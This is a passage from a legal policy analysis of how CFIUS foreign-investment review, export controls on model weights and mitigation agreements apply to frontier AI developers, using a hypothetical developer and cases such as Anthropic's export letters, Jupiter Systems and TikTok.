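It may still be unclear whether the parties had to file if they signed a deal before the change and closed it afterwards. CFIUS decides whether something is a critical technology as of an early date in the deal, usually when the parties sign a binding agreement. In the regulation's example, the State Department adds an American company's product to the munitions list after signing but before closing, and the parties do not have to file. The same reasoning should work in reverse, so weights that were a critical technology when the parties signed in October 2026 would still count as critical technology for that deal. But the regulation does not clearly set a date for deciding whether the technology needs a licence. After 19 November the weights no longer needed one under 4E091, so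 the parties could reasonably argue that they did not have to file.

The new rule is mainly about computing power. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies, among others, remote access to large amounts of computing. This may make it harder for a Chinese company to train its own frontier model. The rule does not make an American developer's weights a critical technology, so it does not affect who must file with CFIUS.

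### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

Commerce had already used another method to control a single company's models. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on its recipient without a published rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), another company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

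On 26 June Commerce sent a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees for Mythos 5. It exempted no one for Fable 5. According to the National Law Review article, access to Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. Later that month, Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions.

It is unclear whether the letters still apply. Commerce did not publish either letter in the Federal Register and could withdraw them without public notice. Fable's return suggests that Commerce dropped or relaxed the requirement for that model, though it may have authorised the release in some other way. The limits on Mythos suggest that the requirement was still in force in July. The November rule does not settle the matter, because Commerce based the letters on legal provisions other than the AI Diffusion Rule.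 An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has also sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce exceeded its authority.

### Whether a letter can create a critical technology

Commerce relied on two provisions. The first, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This provision does not make a model a critical technology, because it restricts items based on who might use them and does not put them on a list. The second is 50 U.S.C. 4817, and technologies that Commerce controls under it are critical technologies.

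The case for treating Anthropic's models as critical technology starts with the wording of the definition. Besides items listed on the Commerce Control List, the definition covers emerging and foundational technologies that Commerce controls under section 4817, whether or not they are listed. That section allows interim controls, and gives informing a person that an export needs a licence as an example. A letter to one company seems to fit that example. It also makes sense that Congress would want CFIUS to see investments in a technology that Commerce has judged dangerous but has not yet covered with a permanent rule.

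Opponents can answer that section 4817 allows controls only on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. Commerce has published nothing showing that it followed this process for Mythos or Fable. If it did not, a court might find that the letter was not a valid control under section 4817, whatever Commerce cited.

Mayer Brown also questions whether a model is "technology" at all. The statute defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of some other item, and Commerce's letter did not identify any such item. A general-purpose model can help with thousands of tasks without being necessary for any one of them. On this view, models fall outside the category for emerging and foundational technologies.

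If letters create critical technologies, fair warning is also a problem, because investors can't look up a private letter as they can the Commerce Control List. An investor could break the filing rule because the company did not tell it about a letter, or was not free to. This objection is weaker for Anthropic than for a start-up whose letter got no publicity, since the press covered Anthropic's letter widely and its models went offline.

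Much of the legal criticism of the letters does not matter for CFIUS. Commerce treated remote access to a model as an export, although BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another Wiley alert, traces that position through several advisory opinions. But the filing test concerns a hypothetical export of the technology itself, and sending a foreign investor a copy of the weights is a much more ordinary export than answering its questions over the internet. A court could reject Commerce's view of remote access and still accept a licence requirement for sending the weights.

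If the letter is still in force, the wording of the definition is probably strong enough that a foreign investor seeking board rights at Anthropic should file. It is much less clear that CFIUS could penalise an investor that did not. The issue is limited to Anthropic. Another developer with an equally capable model but no letter would have no critical technology on this ground, even though its weights would be just as useful to a thief.

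Commerce could remove the doubt by publishing a control on weights. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items it wants to control before writing a permanent entry. BIS controls items in that series for regional stability reasons, as it did with 4E091, so any developer's weights that met the technical description would be a critical technology.

### Four investors in one developer

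Consider an imaginary American developer called Tarn. It trains a frontier model for writing software and sells access to businesses. Its weights are closed, it holds little personal data, and it has no other critical technology. Four investors approach it:

- a fund that a foreign state owns outright wants 5 percent, with no rights beyond its votes;
- the same fund wants 5 percent and an observer's place on the board;
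- a state-owned company wants 30 percent, with vetoes over the budget and the appointment of senior executives, which together amount to control;
- a German company with only private German shareholders wants to buy all of Tarn.

The foreign state is not an excepted one. The table compares the position when weights have no export control, as under the general rules since November 2026, with the position under a worldwide control like 4E091.

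| Investor | No control on weights: can CFIUS review? | No control on weights: must the parties file? | Worldwide control: can CFIUS review? | Worldwide control: must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State fund, 5%, no rights | No | No | No | No |
| State fund, 5%, board observer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| State-owned company, 30%, vetoes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Private German buyer, 100% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

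The passive state fund is outside CFIUS's jurisdiction in both cases, because it has neither control nor any of the three rights that make a covered investment. The export control matters most for the fund with an observer, because it makes Tarn a TID US business. CFIUS can then review the stake, and the parties must file even though the state's 5 percent is far below the 25 percent threshold. Without the export control, CFIUS cannot review the stake.

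The state-owned company could take control of a frontier developer without having to tell CFIUS, because the test for state-owned buyers applies only to TID US businesses. CFIUS could still review the deal if it found out. If the weights were export-controlled, the company would have to file under both this test and the one for critical technology.

If the control applied worldwide, the German buyer would have to file, even though BIS would probably have approved an export to Germany. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a licence exception for many companies from allied countries, but it is not one of the three that excuse a CFIUS filing. A British buyer that qualified as an excepted investor would not have to file. If the control applied only to exports to China and a few other countries, the German buyer would have to file only if a shareholder from one of those countries held at least 25 percent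 of it.

Some of these answers change if Tarn also has a popular chatbot and holds health data on more than a million users. It is then a TID US business even without any export control on its weights. CFIUS could review the fund with an observer, but the fund would not have to file. The state-owned company would have to file, because it meets both the 25 and the 49 percent thresholds. The German buyer still would not have to file, even though it would own the whole company and could do as it liked with the weights.

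## How CFIUS decides a case and what conditions it can impose

Suppose Tarn agrees to sell the state-owned company the 30 percent stake, with vetoes over the budget and senior appointments, and they report the deal to CFIUS. The committee then has a limited number of days to decide whether the deal endangers national security and, if it does, whether conditions would remove the danger. CFIUS can also start a case itself, and in 2025 it requested filings for nine deals that nobody had reported.

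### The timetable

The parties can file either a declaration or a notice. A declaration is a short form that CFIUS has 30 days to assess. According to CFIUS, in its annual report to Congress for 2025, it can then clear the deal, ask for a full notice, tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the form, or start a review on its own authority. A notice contains much more information and starts a longer process:

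| Stage | Time limit | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 45 days | Clearance, or a move to investigation |
| Investigation | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | Clearance, with or without conditions, or referral to the President |
| President's decision | 15 days | The President announces publicly whether the deal may go ahead |

A foreign government controls Tarn's buyer, so the case would go to investigation unless CFIUS determined that the deal would not harm national security. In 2025 the median case took 45 days if it closed in review and 91 days if it closed in investigation.

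Parties who run out of time can ask to withdraw their notice and file a new one, which restarts the clock. In most of the 2025 withdrawals, CFIUS had told the parties that the deal posed a risk, and they wanted longer to consider CFIUS's terms. But under a November 2024 rule discussed in Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), CFIUS can give parties as little as three business days to answer each proposal. The clock stops when Congress fails to fund the agencies, and funding lapses between October 2025 and April 2026 froze deadlines for more than 120 days in total.

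A buyer could get access to model weights before CFIUS decides a case. Parties who file voluntarily may close the deal before the decision, and even before closing, the buyer's engineers may ask to inspect the model to check what they are paying for. CFIUS can suspend a deal or impose interim conditions while a case is open. It imposed interim conditions in two cases filed in 2025 and negotiated them in a third. For Tarn, the obvious interim condition would be to deny the buyer access to the weights, architecture and training code until the case ends.

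### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

CFIUS must complete a risk analysis that includes credible evidence before it can suspend a deal, impose conditions on it or refer it to the President. CFIUS explains the three parts of this analysis in its published risk framework.

**Threat** depends on the foreign person's intent and capability to harm national security. CFIUS would look at the government behind Tarn's buyer, its record on weapons proliferation, its ties to third parties, and whether it had been buying other companies in the same field. Capability includes the means to use a stolen model. A state with few advanced chips could do little with Tarn's weights, but it could pass them to a state with many.

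**Vulnerability** is how far the nature of the American business exposes national security to harm. Tarn's vulnerability would depend on how many people and machines can read the weights and whether anyone would notice a large outgoing transfer. The terms of the deal matter too, because a buyer who can veto the budget can block security spending.

**Consequence** is the harm that could reasonably follow if the buyer exploited the vulnerability. If Tarn's model can find exploitable flaws in software, a hostile state could use it to attack American networks. Losing Tarn's weights would matter much less if an equally capable model were already free to download. The statute also lets CFIUS consider the effect on American technological leadership in areas that affect national security, so losing that leadership could count as harm even without an attack.

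Tarn's buyer would have a weak argument that other laws already deal with the problem, because no general export control covers model weights. An investor in Anthropic might have a stronger one if Commerce's June 2026 letters are still in force.

CFIUS staff published a matrix of common risks on 29 July 2026, as Simpson Thacher's *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance* (2026) reports. The matrix does not mention AI, but three of its eight categories fit model weights: technology transfer, information security and cybersecurity. Under technology transfer, the threat includes a buyer whose actions could result in an unauthorised transfer, and conditions are meant to prevent transfers "whether intentional or unintentional". That wording seems to cover a careless owner as well as a hostile one. But the matrix is only illustrative, and the regulations still define threat by intent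 and capability. If the German company that wanted to buy all of Tarn had poor cybersecurity, CFIUS would probably find it easier to persuade the company to accept conditions than to justify blocking the deal.

It is also hard to prove how dangerous a model is. CFIUS needs people who can test models, or at least judge other people's tests. In 2025 Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis, with scientists and engineers, to work on CFIUS cases.

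### Safe harbour and confidentiality

Once CFIUS clears a deal, the deal has a "safe harbour", meaning that neither the committee nor the President will review it again except in specific circumstances. These include a material misstatement by the parties or a material violation of a mitigation agreement. Without this assurance, few businesses would spend billions on a company that the government might later make them sell.

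For an AI developer, the safe harbour stays in force long after the facts behind the decision have changed. If CFIUS cleared the 30 percent stake when Tarn's best model was a useful coding assistant, the buyer would keep its rights after Tarn trained a far more capable model. CFIUS can reduce this problem by attaching conditions that also apply to future models. It sometimes requires government approval before an investor increases its ownership or gains new rights.

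The law also requires CFIUS, with some exceptions, to keep the parties' information confidential, including the fact that they have filed. The President has to announce his decisions. According to White & Case's *CFIUS Announces Enforcement Updates, Including Details on Large Penalty Assessments*, CFIUS may disclose more about a penalty when the company has already made the review or its obligations public. Otherwise, outsiders usually learn about a case only if one of the parties discloses it.

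The published statistics don't show how many AI developers CFIUS has reviewed. CFIUS sorts cases by standard industry codes, and none of those in its tables is specific to AI. A company like Tarn might appear under software publishing, computer systems design or scientific research. It would appear in the separate count of critical technology companies only if its weights, or something else it made, met the definition of critical technology. The public might therefore not know whether an investor's promise not to access a laboratory's weights is a binding agreement with CFIUS or only a statement in a press release.

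### The 2025 caseload

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, including 140 declarations (the short form) and 207 full notices. This was the first annual rise since 2022, and Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes it entirely to declarations. Parties said 51 of the declarations were mandatory. CFIUS cleared 92 of the 140 declarations without a full notice, asked for a full notice in 36 cases, could not reach a conclusion in 11, and allowed one withdrawal.

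Of the 207 notices, 114 went to investigation and 61 were withdrawn. The parties filed again in 51 of those 61 cases and abandoned the other ten deals. They dropped three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS could not find adequate conditions or the parties rejected the ones it proposed. Two other cases ended in presidential orders, so CFIUS stopped about nine deals on security grounds. Clifford Chance notes that such effective blocks increased, possibly because parties filed more sensitive deals. Over the ten years to 2025, only nine of 2,263 notices led to presidential decisions, so most buyers who cannot satisfy CFIUS evidently give up before the President acts.

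CFIUS cleared 67 percent of distinct deals in the declaration period or the first 45 days of a notice, not counting days when a funding lapse paused its deadlines.

The country totals count filings, so a deal that the parties withdrew and refiled appears more than once. Investors from China filed the most notices, but investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada accounted for the most distinct deals.

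| Investor's home | Notices | Declarations | Filings involving critical technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 33 | 5 | 8 |
| Japan | 23 | 18 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| Canada | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| Germany | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Israel | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| France | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Singapore | 10 | 13 | 7 |

In all, 166 filings involved critical technology companies. China had more filings than any country except Japan, but only eight of China's involved these companies. Chinese investors may have stopped trying to buy them because they expect a refusal, though these figures can't show how many deals investors never attempted.

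CFIUS applied conditions to 25 notices, or about 12 percent of the total, but cleared only 15 of those deals, or about 7 percent of the total, under a mitigation agreement. The other ten seem to be two abandoned deals that left some risk behind, five abandoned deals with conditions that applied until the buyer had withdrawn, and the three cases with interim measures. An agreement after a failed deal could matter for an AI developer if the buyer had already seen its training methods or received a copy of a model.

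CFIUS cleared about 14 percent of notices with mitigation conditions in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023, but 8 percent in 2024, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026).

### What goes into a mitigation agreement

A mitigation agreement is a binding contract between the government and the parties to a deal. CFIUS has to be satisfied that its terms are reasonably likely to work and that the government can verify, monitor and enforce compliance. At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. The terms it used that year included:

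- limits on sharing intellectual property or technical information with the investor;
- separate computer networks, with access to sensitive systems for authorised people only;
- facilities and equipment that stay in the United States, and government consent before data storage moves;
- a security officer, director or board observer whom the government has approved;
- advance approval of visits by foreign nationals;
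- proxy agreements or voting trusts, which take voting power out of the investor's hands;
- independent monitors and audits.

The government may also take a right in the company itself. Nippon Steel of Japan bought U.S. Steel in 2025 after agreeing to give the American government a "golden share", a special share that requires the government's consent for certain company decisions. Dechert thinks this tool could become relevant in other high-profile deals. A golden share in Tarn could let the government veto a licence of the weights or their transfer abroad. The veto would cover only the company's formal decisions, so it would not stop an employee from secretly copying the weights.

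### Terms that would protect weights

CFIUS has not published a mitigation agreement for a frontier developer, but it could adapt terms that it uses elsewhere. The simplest would ban the investor's staff from any system that holds the weights. It would need to define access broadly, because an administrator who can grant permissions can get the file without having permission to read it. The agreement would also have to specify which files it covers, because compressed copies, versions that Tarn has trained further for a customer, and checkpoints saved during training can all be as useful as the main file. According to a compliance article on JD Supra, agreements often define access, affiliation and protected assets broadly or ambiguously so that the terms still work as a company changes. This helps with new models, but it also makes the rules easier for employees to misunderstand.

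Even if a ban on access to the model's weights worked perfectly, the investor could still buy access to the model like any other customer, collect millions of answers, and train its own model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The copy would probably be worse than the original, but making it would not violate the ban. CFIUS could also limit the investor's use of the service, although a third company could buy access on the investor's behalf.

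CFIUS could also require Tarn to keep every copy of the model weights in the United States. This would keep foreign governments from seizing the machines that hold them, and inspectors could check the data centres that Tarn disclosed. But an engineer abroad could still log in to an American server and download the weights unless the agreement also restricted remote access. Foreign customers would also want faster service from data centres near them, so Tarn would ask CFIUS for exceptions, and each one would add another site to guard.

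Another term would require Tarn to log every access to the weights and send the records to a monitor. Logs may deter employees and help investigators, but they record a theft only after it has begun, and an insider with enough authority may be able to change them. A limit on outgoing traffic would give someone time to stop a theft. At ten megabits per second, a two-terabyte file takes more than 18 days to leave, rather than a few hours. Compressing the file would shorten that, as would splitting it among several connections unless the limit applied to the whole system.

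CFIUS could insist on approving Tarn's head of security and anyone who can copy the weights. This would keep out the investor's own candidates and people with obvious foreign ties, but it would not stop an approved engineer from later taking a bribe. The head of security also depends on the company for staff and money, so an owner who dislikes the restrictions can leave positions empty and delay purchases without dismissing anyone. The agreement would work better if it set a minimum security budget and let the head of security report problems directly to the government.

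These terms would protect Tarn better together than separately. But each added term would make that protection depend more on the everyday conduct of Tarn's staff, and the government would have to monitor that conduct for as long as the investor owned the shares.

### Monitors, site visits and penalties

Treasury and at least one other agency monitor each agreement. They read the company's reports, visit its premises, and sometimes require it to hire an independent monitor. Cook, Levesque and Shahid argue in *Third Party Monitors in CFIUS National Security Mitigation Agreements* that a monitor's constant presence and technical knowledge let it adapt oversight to the business. All three work for Ankura, a consultancy that offers such monitoring, but their argument is still plausible for an AI developer, where someone would need to understand how engineers move models between machines.

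The government's own visits are much less frequent. CFIUS made 40 in 2025, about one for every six agreements. It made 79 in 2024, but MLex (2026) calculates an average of 39 for the other four of the last five years, so 2024 looks like the exception. Even at the 2024 rate, most companies would not get a visit in a given year. Occasional inspections can show whether Tarn has the right systems and policies, but they are unlikely to catch someone copying a file.

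GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) found that CFIUS had no documented committee-wide process for deciding on enforcement. Officials said this made it harder to respond to some violations. Treasury agreed with GAO's recommendations.

The largest penalty CFIUS has announced is its $60 million settlement with T-Mobile US in 2024. T-Mobile had signed a national security agreement in 2018, when it was merging with Sprint under the control of the German company Deutsche Telekom. Between August 2020 and June 2021, T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data and did not report some incidents promptly. CFIUS issued a notice of penalty in 2023. According to Hunton's *CFIUS Fines T-Mobile $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access and Breach Response*, the committee concluded that the violations had harmed national security and that the late reports had delayed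 its response.

The case shows that CFIUS will penalize a company even when its owner is from a friendly country. But the penalty came about three years after the violations ended. If Tarn's weights had leaked in the same way, a rival might have replaced the stolen model with a better one by then. The $60 million penalty was also less than the reported cost of training GPT-4. Neither a fine nor a forced sale can recover copied weights, so these sanctions work only by making companies more careful beforehand.

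### TikTok and conditions on an algorithm

TikTok is the closest public example of a government trying to separate a foreign owner from an algorithm. In 2017, TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, bought Musical.ly, a video app run from Shanghai, and later merged it into TikTok. CFIUS had jurisdiction because Musical.ly had an office and many users in the United States. In August 2020, after a CFIUS review, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell. ByteDance instead negotiated over an agreement under which a separate American subsidiary would run the US service. Oracle, an American cloud company, would store US users' data and inspect the source code, including the code that recommends videos.

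The government eventually rejected the proposal. It told the courts that it could not reliably verify compliance, because the code was huge and the American service would still depend on ByteDance's engineers in China. Even strict terms in a mitigation agreement are of little use if nobody can check compliance. Model weights are in one respect harder to inspect than source code, because reviewers can read code line by line but cannot learn much about a model's behaviour by reading billions of numbers.

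In 2024 Congress passed a law that required the sale of TikTok's American business and barred the new business from cooperating with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm. After several extensions, ByteDance spun off a separate company in 2026 to run TikTok in the United States. Mondaq's *Foreign Investment into the United States* describes this as resolving the national security concerns, which may be too generous, because ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 percent and still has the original algorithm. The new company said it would retrain the algorithm on American users' data in Oracle's cloud, which may make it harder for ByteDance to influence what Americans see.

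For TikTok this was tolerable, because the main worries were manipulation and data collection, and ByteDance had written the algorithm. If a foreign buyer acquired Tarn, by contrast, the weights would start under American control, and the conditions would have to keep the new owner from ever getting a copy. Code inspections and retraining would do little to prevent that. A ban on technical cooperation, like the one in the 2024 law, is a closer model. Few buyers would pay for a developer on those terms unless they wanted only the profits.

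### The America First Investment Policy

On 21 February 2025 the White House issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum calling for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and easier investment by allies. The White House told agencies to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements. It instead favoured concrete actions that a company can finish by a set date, as A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* explains.

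There is a good case for ending mitigation agreements that are no longer needed. Each agreement costs the company money and takes up the time of officials who could be monitoring a more dangerous one. Freshfields' *After the mitigation boom* (2026) describes "zombie" agreements that continue after the original risk has gone or new rules have addressed it. It also says most agreements bind investors from allied countries, because CFIUS has generally not trusted Chinese parties to comply. Freshfields advises companies that want to end such agreements, but its argument about officials' limited time is reasonable. CFIUS ended 25 agreements in 2024 and 23 in 2025.

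A time limit suits some obligations about weights. The strictest protection for a particular model could end once anyone can download an equally capable one. But Tarn would keep training new models, and its investor would keep its shares and vetoes. Controlling access to weights is a daily task, unlike selling a factory or deleting a database, which a company can finish by a set date. Without a long agreement, officials would have to block the deal or accept the risk.

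Their one other option might be to change the deal itself. Before closing, the state-owned company could permanently give up its vetoes and any right to technical information, keeping a purely financial stake. This is a concrete step with a deadline, and it leaves the government much less to monitor. These terms would suit an investor that wanted a return, so a refusal might suggest other motives.

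The policy has probably not changed practice much so far. Dechert notes that the fall in cases cleared with mitigation started before the Trump administration and that the figures do not establish a cause. CFIUS also used conditions of some kind as often in 2025 as in 2024.

The policy's other main element, a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries, became the Known Investor Program. According to Pillsbury, the fast track is meant to include sovereign wealth funds, and investors would have to avoid partnering with America's foreign adversaries. Treasury began a pilot in 2025 and asked for public comments by 18 March 2026. Frequent investors give CFIUS detailed information before they have a deal to file, so officials don't have to start over each time. Squire Patton Boggs' *Better, Faster and Stronger* (2026) lists questions about limited partners, frequent co-investors,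 governance, strategy, and the backgrounds of directors and officers.

Supporters can argue that this would improve security as well as speed, since CFIUS could trace a fund's owners without a 45-day deadline. But Dechert advises investors not to assume that taking part will shorten the legal timetable, at least until Treasury settles the procedures.

Officials might mistake a familiar investor for a safe one. CFIUS can learn a good deal about the threat from an investor's questionnaire, but nothing about who can copy Tarn's weights, and the answers may be out of date by the time of the deal. A fund that answered fully and honestly in January could take on a new co-investor in June and buy into Tarn in September. CFIUS would still have to ask who the co-investor was and examine Tarn's security from the beginning.

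## Deals that close without review

CFIUS can question a fund about a new co-investor only if it knows about the deal. The parties decide whether to report a deal unless it meets one of the tests for mandatory filing. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the regime as "largely a voluntary one". CFIUS uses the term "non-notified transaction" for a deal that it could review but that nobody filed.

Compulsory filing would overwhelm officials with harmless purchases, so the law gives buyers an incentive to file instead. A cleared deal gets the safe harbour, while the government can reopen an unreported one at any time. Former officials told Congress that this leaves an unreported deal "open to executive branch scrutiny permanently", the Congressional Research Service notes. That should worry a buyer who plans to own a company for decades much more than one who only wants to copy its model weights.

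### How CFIUS looks for unreported deals

CFIUS finds these deals through referrals from government agencies, public tips, classified reporting, press coverage, commercial databases, notifications from Congress and the parties' own disclosures. It is hiring more staff to look for them and trying out new tools and datasets. Treasury's new Office of Research and Analysis has data specialists who could help a case officer judge whether an obscure start-up is working on anything sensitive.

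Some of these sources work better than others for finding deals that involve AI developers. The press usually covers a billion-dollar funding round at a famous laboratory within hours. For a smaller round, a commercial database may list the main investors but not the people behind a minor investor. An employee can send a tip only if they know who the new owner is and that the government might care. A sale from one private shareholder to another may leave no public trace.

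In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of possible non-notified transactions. It investigated 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing for nine. In two other cases the parties filed after CFIUS contacted them, without a formal request.

The figures show that CFIUS screens a very large number of deals quickly, but not how well it screens them. Many of the thousands of deals probably had no foreign buyer or involved a company with nothing sensitive to protect. The drop from 62 inquiries to nine requests doesn't mean that the other deals were safe. CFIUS may have lacked jurisdiction over some of them, and some inquiries may have continued into 2026.

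The figures also cannot show how many deals CFIUS missed, because they count only the deals it found. To estimate the number missed, someone would have to take a random sample of funding rounds, trace every investor, and check how many reviewable deals CFIUS did not know about. The figures don't show how long CFIUS took to find each deal either, since one found after a week counts the same as one found after four years.

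### Jupiter Systems

CFIUS took four years to find the sale of Jupiter Systems, the video equipment maker that a court put into receivership in May 2026. Most CFIUS cases are confidential, but the government had to describe this one in court.

Jupiter has about 30 employees. Its processors run the large screens in command centres, and it has sold products to every branch of the American military, according to The Wire China's *Behind the Screens* (2026). Its website listed the National Security Agency, the CIA and NASA among its customers, as the law firm Wiley notes in *President Trump Issues CFIUS Divestment Order of Chinese-owned Jupiter Systems* (2025). Suirui, a Beijing company that sells video communication software, paid $7.5 million for Jupiter.

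Suirui did not hide the purchase very carefully. Within months it announced a new chief executive for Jupiter, yet the government did not find out about the sale until 2024. In the meantime, Jupiter bought more of its parts from China and hired more staff there, according to court documents. The Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2020 | Suirui's Hong Kong subsidiary buys all of Jupiter without filing |
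| March 2024 | CFIUS asks the parties for a notice |
| October 2024 | The parties file it |
| December 2024 | CFIUS identifies security risks; the parties later reject its proposed conditions |
| January 2025 | CFIUS rejects the notice because of late answers, and the parties refuse to refile |
| 7 April 2025 | Treasury starts a formal review itself |
| 8 July 2025 | President Trump orders Suirui to sell |
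| 3 February 2026 | The deadline, which officials had extended twice, passes without a sale |

The order came 1,957 days after the purchase. In that time, an owner could have sent out a two-terabyte file of model weights more than 10,000 times at four and a half hours per copy, or about 100 times if a limit on outgoing traffic had slowed each copy to 18 days.

Better detection would have saved at most the first four years. CFIUS took another sixteen months to reach an order after it asked for a filing, and the parties took seven of those months to file. An AI developer's new owner could delay similarly, so CFIUS would need to impose interim conditions on access to the weights as soon as it opened a case.

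*Regarding the Acquisition of Jupiter Systems, LLC by Suirui International Co., Limited* (Federal Register, 2025), the President's order, barred Suirui's staff from Jupiter's source code, technical information and computer systems from the day he signed it. After selling Jupiter, Suirui would have to certify that it had destroyed or handed over every copy of the code it was required to give up. CFIUS could demand an audit, but the order let American officials inspect only premises in the United States, so they would need Suirui's cooperation to find a copy kept in Beijing.

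Suirui's founder told American officials in December 2025 that he reported each meeting with them to the Chinese authorities and had to comply with both American and Chinese rules, according to The Wire China. A Chinese owner of an AI developer could face the same conflict, and officials in Beijing might have their own reasons to delay a sale.

The court's reasoning should help the government in an AI case. Suirui argued that nobody had shown any harm in the years since the purchase. According to Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026), the judge accepted that the risk came from Suirui's control of Jupiter and did not require proof of misconduct. Proving that an owner had copied model weights could be almost impossible, so requiring such proof would make the power to order a sale nearly useless.

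The ruling was preliminary, and Suirui's appeal was still pending in early July 2026. Jupiter Systems (2026) told customers on 29 May that it was "operating as usual", but less than three weeks later the receiver projected that the company's cash would run out by mid-July.

### Staged investments

A start-up that needs money quickly may sell a foreign fund a passive stake now and promise it a board seat once CFIUS approves. Mandatory filings are due at least 30 days before completion, so the parties need to know which stage counts as completion.

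Treasury clarified in guidance published in May 2023 that a deal's completion date is the earliest date on which the investor receives any of the equity, even if its rights take effect later. In Treasury's example, a company acquires 25 percent of another on 1 July but cannot exercise control until CFIUS has reviewed the deal. The completion date is still 1 July, and if filing is compulsory the parties must file by 1 June.

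The law firm Covington (2023) objected that this contradicted Treasury's own explanation of the rules in 2020. Lawyers had understood that explanation to mean that the filing deadline depended on the first stage CFIUS could review, so a purely passive first stage needed no filing. Covington gives the example of an investor who buys 4.9 percent of a company and will get another 4.9 percent and a board seat if the company meets certain targets. The guidance seems to require a filing before the first purchase, even though the company may miss the targets and the investor may never get the seat. Covington also warned that the change would make it harder for young companies with critical technologies to raise money in time.

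CFIUS still has a good reason to review the whole deal at the start. Once a developer has spent a foreign investor's money on computing power, it will want to keep that investor happy and will probably want the second payment as well. CFIUS can refuse the board seat at that stage, but the investor keeps its shares and its relationship with the management.

Parties may be able to avoid the guidance by signing two separate contracts. If a fund buys a passive stake in 2026 and negotiates a board seat in 2028, Covington doubts that CFIUS has the authority to treat the first purchase as one the parties should have reported. They would still have to report the later change if the filing rules covered it. The larger gap is that the guidance covers only mandatory filings, so it does not address staged deals that the parties need not report.

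### Special purpose vehicles, resold shares and silent partners

A special purpose vehicle is a company or partnership that exists to hold a particular investment. Suppose an American fund manager has the right to buy $50 million of shares in Tarn, the imaginary developer, but does not have the money. He sets up a Delaware company to hold the shares and sells interests in it to twenty investors, one of which is another vehicle with twenty investors. For these shares, Tarn's share register lists only the Delaware company.

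Resold shares can be even harder to trace. An early employee who wants cash may sell to an outsider if Tarn agrees to register the buyer. If Tarn refuses, the employee can keep the shares and sign a private contract promising the outsider the proceeds of their eventual sale. Tarn's share register stays the same, though the outsider now has the financial interest.

In many of these cases CFIUS would have no jurisdiction even if it knew who every investor was, because the rules on investment funds depend mainly on who makes the decisions. Concealment matters more when the real arrangement differs from the official one, for example when a silent investor can replace the manager or the manager has promised in a side letter to pass on technical information.

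CFIUS can investigate such arrangements once it learns of the deal and has a case. A second piece of guidance from May 2023 confirmed that it may ask about every foreign investor in a deal, direct or indirect, including a fund's limited partners. Before that, according to Covington, well-known funds from allied countries could often give only a summary of their limited partners, or leave out details of anyone with less than 5 percent of the American business. CFIUS may now ask for names, ultimate owners and side letters, even if the fund has promised its investors confidentiality.

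Public cases from outside AI show that a buyer's name can be misleading. Suirui set up its Hong Kong subsidiary in 2020 specifically to buy Jupiter. CFIUS was concerned about a company further up the ownership chain, which indirectly held part of Suirui and could appoint one of its directors. That company was on the American list of Chinese military companies.

Another buyer, HieFo, was a Delaware company, so a search by place of incorporation would have classed it as American. The President found that a Chinese citizen controlled it, and in January 2026 he ordered it to give up the chip business it had bought from Emcore in 2024. The parties had filed only after CFIUS's non-notified team investigated, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation To Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip And Wafer* (2026).

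Even Jupiter's earlier ownership is hard to establish. The Congressional Research Service says that Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics company, bought Jupiter in 2017, while The Wire China reports that InFocus, an American projector maker, bought it in 2015. InFocus belonged to a businessman who was also Foxconn's chief strategy officer and had bought the company with $45 million borrowed from a Cayman Islands fund. The fund's only current director was then a senior finance executive at Foxconn. A loan doesn't make the lender an owner, but a share register may not show who paid for the shares.

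A hidden investor who held 0.1 percent of Tarn through two investment vehicles would not get access to the weights. He might get investor updates, invitations to company events and introductions to engineers, which would help an intelligence service looking for someone to recruit. A hidden owner with control would be much more dangerous, but harder to conceal at a large developer, where many people would notice who was giving instructions. It would be easier to hide one at a small laboratory like Jupiter.

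Developers are in a better position than CFIUS to prevent this, because they choose whom to sell to. Tarn could require investors to use their own money, refuse transfers to investment vehicles, or demand a list, updated each year, of everyone behind a vehicle. Private contracts over resold shares would still be hard to detect, and a developer that urgently needed cash for its next training run would be tempted to ask fewer questions.

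### Penalties for failing to file

When filing is voluntary, parties who don't file break no rule. Even in its complaint against Suirui, the Justice Department does not allege that the company had a duty to file in 2020. Suirui's later offence was missing the deadline to sell, for which CFIUS can also impose fines.

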